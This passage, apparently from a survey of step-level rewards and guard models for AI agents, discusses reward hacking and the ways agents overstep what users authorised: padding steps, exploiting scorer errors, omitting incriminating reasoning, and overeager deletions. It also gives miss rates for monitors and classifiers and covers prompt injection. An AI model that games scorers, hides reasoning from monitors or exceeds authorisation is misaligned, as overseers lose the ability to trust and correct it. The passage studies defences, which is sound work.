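In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed both splitting and merging when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. One of their rewards gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. With this reward, solutions grew longer as training went on, and the reward kept rising. The model correctly solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. The longer solution used separate steps for remarks, such as noting that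 a number is written in base $b$. The paper compares four ways of using step scores, and this one produced the least accurate model.

With a different reward, which gave each correct step $1/K$ in a solution with $K$ steps, the model learned to merge its whole solution into one step. A fully correct solution always earned 1 in total, but the method then standardised the rewards over all steps in the group and gave each step the sum of the standardised rewards from that step on. In a group of two correct solutions, one with a single step and one with four, the five step rewards are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.30. The single step gets (1 − 0.40)/0.30 = +2.0. Each of the four steps has a standardised reward of −0.5, so the first of them gets −2.0. Training therefore discourages the four-step solution even though every step is correct.

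The cause there was the division by the number of steps, not an explicit penalty on length, but both reward merging steps. Rahman and colleagues also found that a policy can exploit a weakness in the scorer by writing longer solutions. Their most accurate model came from a method that uses step verdicts only to avoid penalizing correct steps in failed solutions and rewarding wrong steps in successful ones. Without a penalty on extra steps, solutions grew longer under this method too, because the scorer missed most errors in long solutions.

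These failures may not carry over fully to agents. A model solving a math problem can start a new step at any point, while an agent that splits an action uses up part of its budget. Merging actions is easier for an agent and can be more dangerous. In the backup task, if the agent uses a single script to copy the reports and then delete the originals, it can't read the error message about the full drive before the deletion.

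### Step rewards that cancel out

One form of step reward is provably safe from such loops and padding. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) under the name potential-based shaping. The developer chooses a function $\Phi(s)$, the potential, that says how promising each state is. The agent then receives its usual reward plus

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t),$$

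where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that applies to the usual reward. The theorem is that this leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the developer picks.

The proof adds up the extra rewards over a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All the terms in between cancel. If the potential is zero once the run has ended, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's expected return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

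The invented numbers for the backup task illustrate the cancellation. The potential is the chance of success, which starts at 0.60 and moves to 0.65, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Without discounting, the extra rewards are +0.05, +0.25, −0.10 and +0.15. When the agent ends the run, the potential drops to zero, which gives a final extra reward of −0.95. The total is −0.60, as it would be for any other route. Undoing a subgoal and completing it again earns nothing extra, because the potential falls and then rises by the same amount.

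Most learned step scores lack this guarantee because they aren't differences in a potential. For example, a label of +1 for a correct action has no matching −1 elsewhere. The scores of Shang and colleagues are never negative, so their sum never falls as the agent takes more steps. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, showing that any extra reward that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in at least one environment.

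The progress scores of Xi and colleagues come closer to potential-based shaping. Each is the change in value score from one step to the next, so the intermediate values cancel and the sum is the last value score minus the first. Unless the developer sets the potential, here the value score, to zero at the end of the run, the policy can gain reward by ending in a state that the scorer overrates. Judging in hindsight also breaks the cancellation. The potential must depend only on the current state, but a judge that reads the whole run can rate the same state differently depending on what happened later.

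Averaging breaks it as well. The total of −0.60 averages −0.12 per step over five steps and −0.03 over twenty, so the longer run now looks better. If the scores were potential differences, averaging, which Wan and colleagues use to fix the problem with sums, would therefore reward longer runs.

Even a perfect potential guarantees only that the best policy under the underlying reward stays the best. If that reward comes from a judge, as it does with SeekJudge, that policy may still exploit the judge's errors.

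### Rules that penalise but never reward

A more practical protection is to use fixed rules to detect known tricks. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did this for command-line agents in *Lean4AgenticRL*. The agent first writes a plan. After the run, a language model assigns each step to a stage of the plan, and the reward system checks whether each stage met its goal. Code makes some of these checks, partly in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and a language model makes the rest.

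If a stage calls for several rounds of fixing and retesting, the agent can run the same test command several times without changing anything, and the judge may accept this as a real effort. The rules therefore penalise the third identical command in a row, commands that do nothing, commands that print a fixed text, and scripts that only print. Code applies these rules, so the agent can't avoid a penalty with a persuasive explanation. A step that breaks no rule gets zero rather than a bonus, because the agent could exploit a bonus too. At 0.1 per clean step, twenty pointless but permitted steps would earn 2.0.

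The reward system also limits how much the judge's verdict on a stage can matter. These are the rewards for a step:

| | Stage goal met | Stage goal missed | Step breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeds | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Run fails | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 or −1.2 |

In a successful run, a step that breaks no rules always earns a higher reward than any step in a failed run, so the agent can't make up for failure by getting good verdicts from the judge. The verdicts and penalties apply only to tasks where either none or at least 75% of the rollouts succeeded. On other tasks, the agent trains on the outcome alone. But when every rollout fails, the outcomes are all the same and GRPO has little except the judge's verdicts to compare, so these are the tasks where the agent gains most from misleading the judge.

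Wang, Friedland and colleagues tested the rules by training a 9-billion-parameter agent for 30 steps with and without them. The agent solved 56.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the rules and 49.4% without them, a difference of 33 issues. Without the rules, it repeated commands 66.8% more often than before training, while with them the repetition almost disappeared. But the rules catch only patterns listed in advance. An agent that changed an irrelevant detail of the test command each time might escape the rule against repetition.

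### Penalties on written reasoning

If the scorer reads the agent's written reasoning, the policy can also raise its score by changing how it describes its actions. Suppose the agent in the backup task writes that it will skip the check to save time, and the scorer marks the deletion down because of that sentence. The policy can raise its score by checking the copy or, more easily, by leaving out the sentence. If it leaves out the sentence, the scorer and anyone reading the reasoning to monitor the agent lose the evidence that it planned to skip the check.

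One precaution is to show the scorer only the actions and observations, without the agent's reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did with their judges. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Sun and colleagues' judges of whole runs did almost as well without the reasoning. SeekJudge summarizes each step from the screenshots and the executed action. By contrast, Shang and colleagues' method divides a run into subgoals using the agent's own descriptions of its steps. Adding screenshots to that stage lowered accuracy on CUARewardBench by 0.9 points. But the benchmark's runs are fixed, while a policy in training could learn to describe a useless detour as a sensible subgoal.

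Hiding the reasoning from the scorer removes the direct reward for concealment, but training still affects the reasoning because GRPO normally applies a step's advantage to all the text the policy wrote for that step. A low score for a careless deletion therefore also makes the reasoning that led to it less likely, including any admission that the agent had skipped the check.

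## StepGuard: judging whether an action is safe before it runs

A guard model checks each proposed action before the agent executes it, so it can stop a careless deletion that the agent is about to make. Training on step scores can only make such deletions rarer. StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter guard model released in August 2026, reads the prefix, writes a short analysis, labels the action safe or unsafe, and names the source of any risk it finds.

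A guard can over-block, stopping harmless actions, or under-block, letting harmful ones through. In *StepGuard*'s tests, AgentDoG, another 4-billion-parameter guard, recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. Qwen3-4B, the general model that the researchers turned into StepGuard, recognised only 22.2% of unsafe actions but 98.9% of safe ones.

### Same history, different action

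A guard can learn to over-block from its training data. Suppose every unsafe example has something suspicious in its history and no safe example does. The guard can then predict every label correctly without using the action itself, and it will later block an agent that noticed the problem and dealt with it. Similarly, if delete commands appear only in unsafe examples, the guard can learn to block all deletions.

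StepGuard uses a program to generate data without these shortcuts. A language model plans a task with exactly one step where the agent first does something unsafe, then plays both the agent and its tools to produce a run. The program keeps everything before the unsafe step and generates two other continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action. In the other, it recognises the risk and continues more safely. The program also generates a separate run in which the same tools serve a harmless purpose.

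An invented set for the backup task might look like this:

| History | Next action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The copy tool reports success, but the drive lists only 40 of 212 files | Deletes the originals | Unsafe |
| The same | Declines to delete and explains why | Safe |
| The same | Copies the 172 missing files | Safe |
| The drive lists all 212 files | Deletes the originals | Safe |

The first three actions follow the same history but have different labels, and the first and last rows contain the same command but have different labels. The guard therefore has to use both the command and the history to judge whether the deletion is safe.

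Two tests of the data, done before any reinforcement learning, suggest that the design helps. Adding labels for partial runs raised accuracy from 80.4% to 83.8% on three sets of complete runs. Adding harmless uses of the same tools raised the F1 score from 69.2 to 75.2 on one set of single steps.

StepGuard still relies on these shortcuts sometimes. The researchers read all 575 of its mistakes on their test sets, and 307 were false alarms. Harmless uses of sensitive tools caused 43.6% of the false alarms, and suspicious histories that the agent had handled safely caused another 25.7%.

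StepGuard may also have learned less about dangerous mistakes that come from an agent's own carelessness, because the published counts for its data don't include them among the eight sources of risk. All eight are problems with the request, the tools or the information that the agent receives. The most common, at 62.9% of the examples, is indirect prompt injection, in which instructions meant to redirect the agent are hidden in that information.

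### More weight for the weaker class

StepGuard first learned by imitation from 3,000 of the generated examples. After this stage it blocked too many safe actions, judging 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then trained it on 4,000 more examples with a modified version of GRPO. StepGuard wrote eight answers to each example, and each answer earned 0.5 for the right verdict and another 0.5 if it also named the right source of risk.

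The modification multiplies the usual advantage $A_{i,j}$ of answer $j$ to example $i$ by two weights:

$$A'_{i,j} = c_i\,\omega_i\,A_{i,j}.$$

The weight $c_i$ compensates for unequal numbers of safe and unsafe examples in a batch. The weight $\omega_i$ depends on the accuracy gap $\Delta$, which is the guard's accuracy on the batch's safe examples minus its accuracy on the unsafe ones:

$$\omega_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta,\, 0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is safe,} \\ 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta,\, 0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

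The full method measures $\Delta$ from a chosen target, ignores very small gaps and limits how large the weights can get. The paper uses a target of zero and $\lambda = 2$. The accuracies after imitation give $\Delta = 0.693 - 0.911 = -0.218$, so safe examples get a weight of about 1.44 and unsafe ones keep a weight of 1. The extra weight shrinks as the guard improves on safe examples.

The researchers compared this with plain GRPO and with fixed weights of 1.5 for safe examples and 0.5 for unsafe ones. The figures are percentages.

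| Training | Accuracy, safe | Accuracy, unsafe | Gap | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.3 | 91.1 | 21.8 | 79.7 |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3 | 88.3 | 13.0 | 81.5 |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 85.4 | 77.5 | 7.9 | 81.8 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 78.4 | 86.4 | 8.0 | 82.2 |

Compared with plain GRPO, the adaptive weights narrowed the gap between accuracy on unsafe and safe examples from 13.0 to 8.0 points. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points on unsafe examples and rose by 3.1 on safe ones, and overall accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. The method therefore mostly changes the balance between the two kinds of error. Fixed weights narrowed the gap just as much but overshot, so the guard blocked too few unsafe actions.

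With the adaptive weights, guarded agents' completion rate on harmless tasks rose by 5.4 percentage points on one benchmark and 6.7 on another, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 points on each.

### Accuracy on single steps

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) published the step-level test that StepGuard uses. Each item contains the tools, the history and a proposed action. Some items come from runs on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, and others from AgentHarm, in which users ask for harmful things. Mou and colleagues also trained their own guard, TS-Guard. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

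| Guard | AgentDojo steps | AgentHarm steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (4 billion parameters) | 95.7 | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| TS-Guard (7 billion) | 91.7 | 76.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.9 | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 73.0 | 82.2 | 77.6 |

StepGuard beats GPT-5.4, a much larger general model from March 2026, by 3.5 points on average. Its lead over TS-Guard is too small to mean much. In AgentDojo, 868 of the 1,220 steps are safe, so a guard that never raised an alarm would score 71.1%. Llama Guard 3, built to screen written messages, scores only slightly higher.

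But Llama Guard 3 does best on AgentHarm, where the harm is mostly in the user's request, which message filters are good at recognising. When the researchers added 1,000 examples of harmful requests to StepGuard's training, its accuracy on AgentHarm steps rose by 8.3 points and its average accuracy by 3.4.

### StepGuard in a running agent

The researchers then placed each guard between an agent and its tools. If the guard labels an action unsafe, the agent receives a prompt to reconsider instead of the action's result. AgentDyn is a benchmark like AgentDojo, with longer and less predictable tasks. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded and of harmless tasks that the agent completed:

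| Guard | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 12.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 70.0 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 92.8 | 13.8 | 70.0 |
| StepGuard | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% and lowered the agent's task completion rate by 2.8 points. On AgentDojo, almost no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed no fewer tasks than it did without a guard. But on AgentDyn, nearly half of the attacks that worked without a guard still worked, and the completion rate fell by 6.6 points. Each check took 0.6 seconds, and the checks made up about 7% of the total time on AgentDojo.

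StepGuard interfered more with harmless tasks on AgentHarm. It reduced the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the agent's completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Another guard reduced the harmful behaviour score to 1.3 by blocking so much that the agent completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks.

Unlike these benchmarks, *OSGuard* tests whether an agent does damage while carrying out an ordinary request. It has 45 computer tasks that can each be completed safely or unsafely. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from the browser history, and the unsafe way also deletes the other entries. Without a guard, the agent completed 37.8% of the tasks unsafely. Gemini 3 Pro, the best guard in the study, had judged 79.9% of single actions correctly, but it only reduced unsafe completions to 33.3% and left safe completions at 62.2%.

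Much of the guard's accuracy came from easy examples. On actions drawn from runs of these 45 tasks, it was right only half the time. Situations that mislead the agent may mislead the guard too. The guard in *OSGuard* also has no record of what the agent did earlier.

### Feedback as well as a verdict

A guard that finds an unsafe action can end the run or let the agent try something else. TS-Guard supports the second option by returning its reasoning along with its verdict. It also states whether the user's request is harmful and whether an attack seems to have prompted the action. In training, the verdict and these two judgments each account for a third of the reward.

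Mou and colleagues compared the two options on AgentDojo, with the older model GPT-4o as the agent:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded (%) | User tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 56.2 | 26.9 |
| TS-Guard, an alarm ends the run | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| TS-Guard, the agent gets feedback and continues | 1.2 | 42.8 |

Both versions stop nearly all the attacks, but only feedback lets the agent return to the user's task. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of feedback, because the version that ends the run also has a separate input filter. With a second agent, Qwen2.5-14B, feedback only prevented a drop in task completion. That agent completed 42.6% of tasks without a guard, 36.5% when alarms ended the run and 42.7% with feedback.

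The content of the feedback also matters. On another benchmark, attacks on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only the safety rating, and 7.0% when it received TS-Guard's full output. StepGuard doesn't pass its reasoning to the agent, so it may lose some of this benefit.

### Classifiers that approve real commands

Companies now use similar guards on real work. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve commands, and they accepted 93% of the requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that makes these decisions instead. Actions that can't do much damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, skip the classifier. For the rest, a fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

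Anthropic published error rates for both stages. In an "overeager" action, the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised, such as by deleting shared branches after a vague request to tidy up.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
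| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Dangerous calls are rare, so even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most alarms may be false. Anthropic makes these false alarms tolerable by letting the agent look for another approach after a block. The user is brought in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

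The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the tools' output. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and keeps instructions hidden in tool output from reaching it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted text made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gave no figures for these results, but they suggest that a guard needs the user's request more than it needs the full record.

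This selection can leave out relevant information. In a case like the backup task, the classifier would receive the request to clear the laptop, the copy command and the delete command, but not the error message about the full drive. A later version supplies some facts of this kind directly. For example, the classifier receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved code changes.

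Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users do. In a separate test, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the code repository.

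OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it reviews and that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The approval rate doesn't measure how many dangerous actions get through. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure of 90.3% recall on overeager actions, which would mean that the reviewer misses about one in ten of them.

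These rates depend heavily on the test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of Claude Code with 128 scenarios that varied how vague the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that a model judge, with some human checking, had labelled unsafe. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier. Among those that did, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The limits of a user's permission are hardest to determine when the request is vague, so some of these errors may be disagreements about the label.

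### Duties left undone

An agent can also cause harm by failing to do something, and a guard that only checks whether each action is allowed will miss this. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) raised this objection and used the term "unfulfilled obligation" for a safety measure that the task requires but the agent hasn't carried out.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to add a "Remember me" option to the login page of a web application. The agent changes the login code and stops once the tests pass. It never adds a check that rejects expired sessions, so someone with an old session cookie could still get in. A guard could approve every edit without catching the missing check.

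To find out how common this is, Feng and colleagues took coding runs that passed their functional tests and had a language model label what went wrong in those that failed the security tests. Of GLM-5.3's working solutions, 80.8% were unsafe. Unfulfilled obligations appeared in 56.9% of all its working solutions and forbidden actions in 30.0%. If every unsafe run received at least one label, about half of the working solutions were unsafe only because of an omission, which even a perfect detector of forbidden actions would have missed.

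The distinction depends partly on how the failure is described, since "left out the expiry check" could also be "wrote an insecure login". A stricter guard might have flagged the edit itself. It is harder to argue that a guard should flag any action when the agent creates a temporary file of customer records, which it needs during the task, and then fails to delete it. Creating the file is legitimate, and no later action is wrong.

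The researchers then collected 240 real runs, half of which ended with unmet obligations, and asked models to list what still had to be done. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among existing models but found only 49.0% of the obligations. Three existing guard models, trained to recognise bad content or actions, found at most 5.6%. Obligations are easy to lose track of in a long history. Five general models averaged 42.8% when the earliest obligation arose within four actions of the end, but 25.5% when it arose more than sixteen actions before the end.

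Feng and colleagues trained their own model, ObligationGuard, on 40,000 synthetic runs. Like the StepGuard researchers, they set the labels before generating the runs. A language model selected which obligations to leave undone, then wrote a run that omitted exactly those. The 8-billion-parameter ObligationGuard found 57.5% of the obligations in the real runs. It also listed at least one obligation for 10.8% of the runs that had none.

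ObligationGuard reads the run when the agent first tries to finish and gives the agent a list of what is missing. On 186 coding tasks, this raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 6.5% to 15.1%. A reminder to recheck for safety problems raised it to 8.1%, and a list from Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 12.4%. With ObligationGuard, the share of working solutions hardly changed, from 27.4% to 26.9%.

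The remedy fits a step-level guard if finishing the run counts as an action that is unsafe while a duty remains undone. But the agent must fulfill some duties before then. In the backup task, it must check the copy before it deletes the originals, and a review at the end of the run would reveal a skipped check only after the files were gone.

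## Correcting an agent in mid-run: when a good score does harm

A guard interrupts an agent when its next action looks dangerous. A developer could also interrupt an agent whenever it seems likely to fail its task, and undo its latest action or tell it to reconsider. This may save a failing run, but it can also make the agent abandon an approach that would have worked. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) measured both effects. The paper's scorer predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94, yet acting on its predictions lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

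### An accurate critic

The scorer, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 7,636 steps from agents' runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, labelling each step with the final outcome of its run. They measured the AUROC on 1,372 steps from tasks left out of training. Those steps came from only three agents and 21 tasks, so the critic's scores may partly reflect how hard the task is and how weak the agent is, as with the failure predictors for coding agents.

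If the critic estimates the probability of failure at above 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways. "Rollback" undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again. This is impossible after an irreversible deletion. "Append" keeps the action and adds a warning that it may lead to failure. In both cases, the agent isn't told what is wrong, because the critic outputs only a probability. A run can have up to 15 actions and three interventions.

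### When intervening pays

Suppose an agent attempts each of $N$ tasks once without the critic and once with it. Without the critic, $F$ runs fail and $S$ succeed. With it, $C$ of the failures become successes (recoveries) and $B$ of the successes become failures (disruptions). The change in the success rate is

$$\frac{C-B}{N} = \frac{F}{N}\cdot\frac{C}{F} - \frac{S}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{S} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d,$$

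where $p = F/N$ is the failure rate without the critic, $r = C/F$ is the recovery rate and $d = B/S$ is the disruption rate. The change is positive if $p\,r > (1-p)\,d$. Adding $p\,d$ to both sides gives $p\,(r+d) > d$, so intervening pays only if

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, the agent Qwen3-8B failed 42 without the critic. Interventions recovered 7 of these 42 failures and disrupted 11 of the 58 successes, so $r$ was 0.17 and $d$ was 0.19. The failure rate of 0.42 was below the threshold of 0.53, so the interventions lowered the success rate by 4 points.

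Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deploying a critic. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the same agent had $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold is $0.56/0.68 = 0.82$, which is below the failure rate, and the expected change is

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045,$$

a gain of about 4.5 points.

More than half of the runs that succeeded without the critic failed with it, yet the average success rate rose because few runs had succeeded without it. The published rates are consistent with 150 pairs of runs in which 16 failures became successes and 9 of the 16 successes became failures. Recoveries therefore outnumbered disruptions, although the disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate. The paper sometimes mixes counts with rates. It also advises against intervening if $d/r$, the disruption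 rate divided by the recovery rate, is above 1, which would have ruled out intervening in this pilot, the paper's own favourable case.

On the pilot's own data, the formula only restates the difference between two success rates. Using it to forecast results on other tasks assumes that $r$ and $d$ stay the same, but $d$ was 0.19 on the HotpotQA questions and 0.56 on ALFWorld. The pilot also used only fifty tasks. If interventions made no difference on average, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time.

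Part of both the recovery rate and the disruption rate may be due to chance. Suppose an agent solves any task with probability 0.1 and the intervention has no effect. A second run would still "recover" 10% of the failures and "disrupt" 90% of the successes. The threshold would be 0.90, the same as the failure rate, so the average change would be zero. A disruption rate of 0.56 therefore doesn't mean that the interventions caused all of those failures.

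### Results on three benchmarks

The full tests used 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 GAIA tasks and 202 ALFWorld tasks, usually with three runs of each. The last column gives the range over four set-ups, which combine either rollback or append with either raw or calibrated probabilities. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7–54.7 |
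| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7–70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7–38.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9–14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3–31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2–16.7 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9–8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4–15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3–16.6 |

The critic never raised success on HotpotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, warnings raised Qwen3-8B's success by up to 2.8 points. Rollback raised it by 2.1 points, compared with 4.7 in the pilot. Vasudev and colleagues treat the 2.8-point gain as evidence that warnings help, but not as a precise estimate of how much, because a test of this size can reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. The changes for the other two agents on ALFWorld were too small to distinguish from noise.

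MiniMax-M2.1 did so badly partly because many of its runs ended without an answer. On HotpotQA, the share of such runs rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, as repeated interventions used up its steps.

Vasudev and colleagues also point to calibration as a reason for the difference between the agents, but it can't be the main one. Calibration divides the critic's logit by a constant fitted for each agent. For GLM-4.7 the constant is 8.81, which turns a failure probability of 0.99 into 0.63. For MiniMax it is 1.05, which barely changes the probability. Calibration cut GLM's interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task and left MiniMax's at about 2.7. But without calibration the two agents received similar numbers of interventions, and GLM still lost at most 3 points on HotpotQA.

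The published recovery and disruption counts don't explain why the agents differ. MiniMax has 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions on HotpotQA and GAIA combined, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. The success rates in the table above are probably more reliable, since they match the results of the individual runs.

### Would a better critic help?

A different alarm threshold didn't solve the problem. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and the success rate with rollback was between 43% and 54%. They also compared the critic with simple rules:

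| When the system undoes an action | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| Critic's alarm, threshold 0.7 | 54.0 |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| Critic's alarm, threshold 0.6 | 51.0 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
| At random, 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At random, 50% of steps | 41.7 |

At the standard threshold, the critic's interventions did only two points better than random ones at the same rate, which is within the noise. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from the interruptions themselves.

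Early interruptions did the most damage. Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption on HotpotQA came from an intervention in the first two steps of a run that would otherwise have reached the right answer almost immediately. In one case, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. It already had the answer, but the critic intervened and the agent started a search. The critic flagged the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

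They recommend banning interventions in the first two steps, but this may not suit every task. On ALFWorld, allowing only late interventions removed the gain. The success rate was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback, compared with 5.8% with no critic.

A larger critic was no more accurate. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model in four ways, and its AUROC ranged from 0.752 to 0.927, below the small critic's 0.936. They blame the limited variety of the training data. They didn't use the larger critics to intervene, so one might still do less harm.

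Even perfect predictions would have a limited effect with these interventions. If the system intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, $d$ would be zero and the gain would be $p\,r$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this ceiling on HotpotQA and compared it with running the agent twice and always keeping the better run:

| Agent | No critic | Perfect prediction | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
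| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 |

The gains from perfect prediction are small because $r$ is small, and $r$ depends on the help the agent gets after an alarm. The table therefore gives an upper limit for rollback with this critic, and better advice could raise that limit.

The last column also assumes a perfect selector, which nobody has. When the critic chose between a successful and a failed run of the same task, it was right on 7 of 11 tasks with GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 with Qwen3-8B. This is close to chance, although the sample is tiny, and is what we would expect if the critic's scores mostly reflect how hard the task is.

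### Choosing an action instead of correcting one

Selection can also happen at every step, as in Choudhury's ALFWorld experiments. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) trained a step-level reward model that compares possible actions on a website before the agent executes one.

Web-Shepherd first turns the user's request into a checklist of subgoals. For each proposed action, it writes feedback and then judges whether each item is done ("Yes"), under way ("In Progress") or not done ("No"). An item's score is the probability of "Yes" plus half the probability of "In Progress", and the action's score is the average over the $L$ items:

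$$r(o,a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\big[P_l(\text{Yes}) + 0.5\,P_l(\text{In Progress})\big].$$

Suppose the checklist has three items: find a camera, filter by price, and add the camera to the basket. If the probabilities of "Yes" for these items are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and those of "In Progress" are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, the items score 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05, and the action scores 0.50.

People wrote 851 tasks and carried them out on real websites, which gave 9,473 correct actions for the training data. Several models then proposed alternatives. Rules removed the alternatives that might also have worked, which left 30,960 rejected actions.

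In a test with one correct and four rejected actions at each step, the 8-billion-parameter version of Web-Shepherd ranked the correct action first in 95.7% of steps on tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. GPT-4o did so in 53.6%, but this part of the test had only 69 steps. On three larger sets from real websites, Web-Shepherd scored between 80% and 86%.

Kim, Chae and colleagues then let agents propose five actions at each step and execute the one with the highest score. These are the success rates on 165 WebArena tasks:

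| Scorer | GPT-4o-mini as the agent | GPT-4o as the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 31.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.24 | 26.67 |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55 | 39.39 |

The same scorer was also used for correction: when the score fell from one step to the next, the GPT-4o-mini agent received the written feedback and revised its action. This raised success to 27.88%, a gain of 4.24 points, compared with 10.91 points for selection. The comparison is useful because the scorer, agent and tasks were the same. However, selection always had five candidates, while correction produced a revised action only at some steps, so part of the difference may come from selection's extra attempts.

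An uninformative score does less harm when it is used to select actions than when it is used to raise alarms. If a scorer picks at random from the actions an agent proposes, the agent behaves on average as it would have without the scorer. But raising alarms at random steps lowered Qwen3-8B's performance on HotpotQA by about 8 points.

A scorer that is consistently wrong can still do harm when it is used to choose actions. When GPT-4o-mini scored its own proposed actions without a checklist, its success rate fell from 23.64% to 15.75%.

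### Advice that identifies the problem

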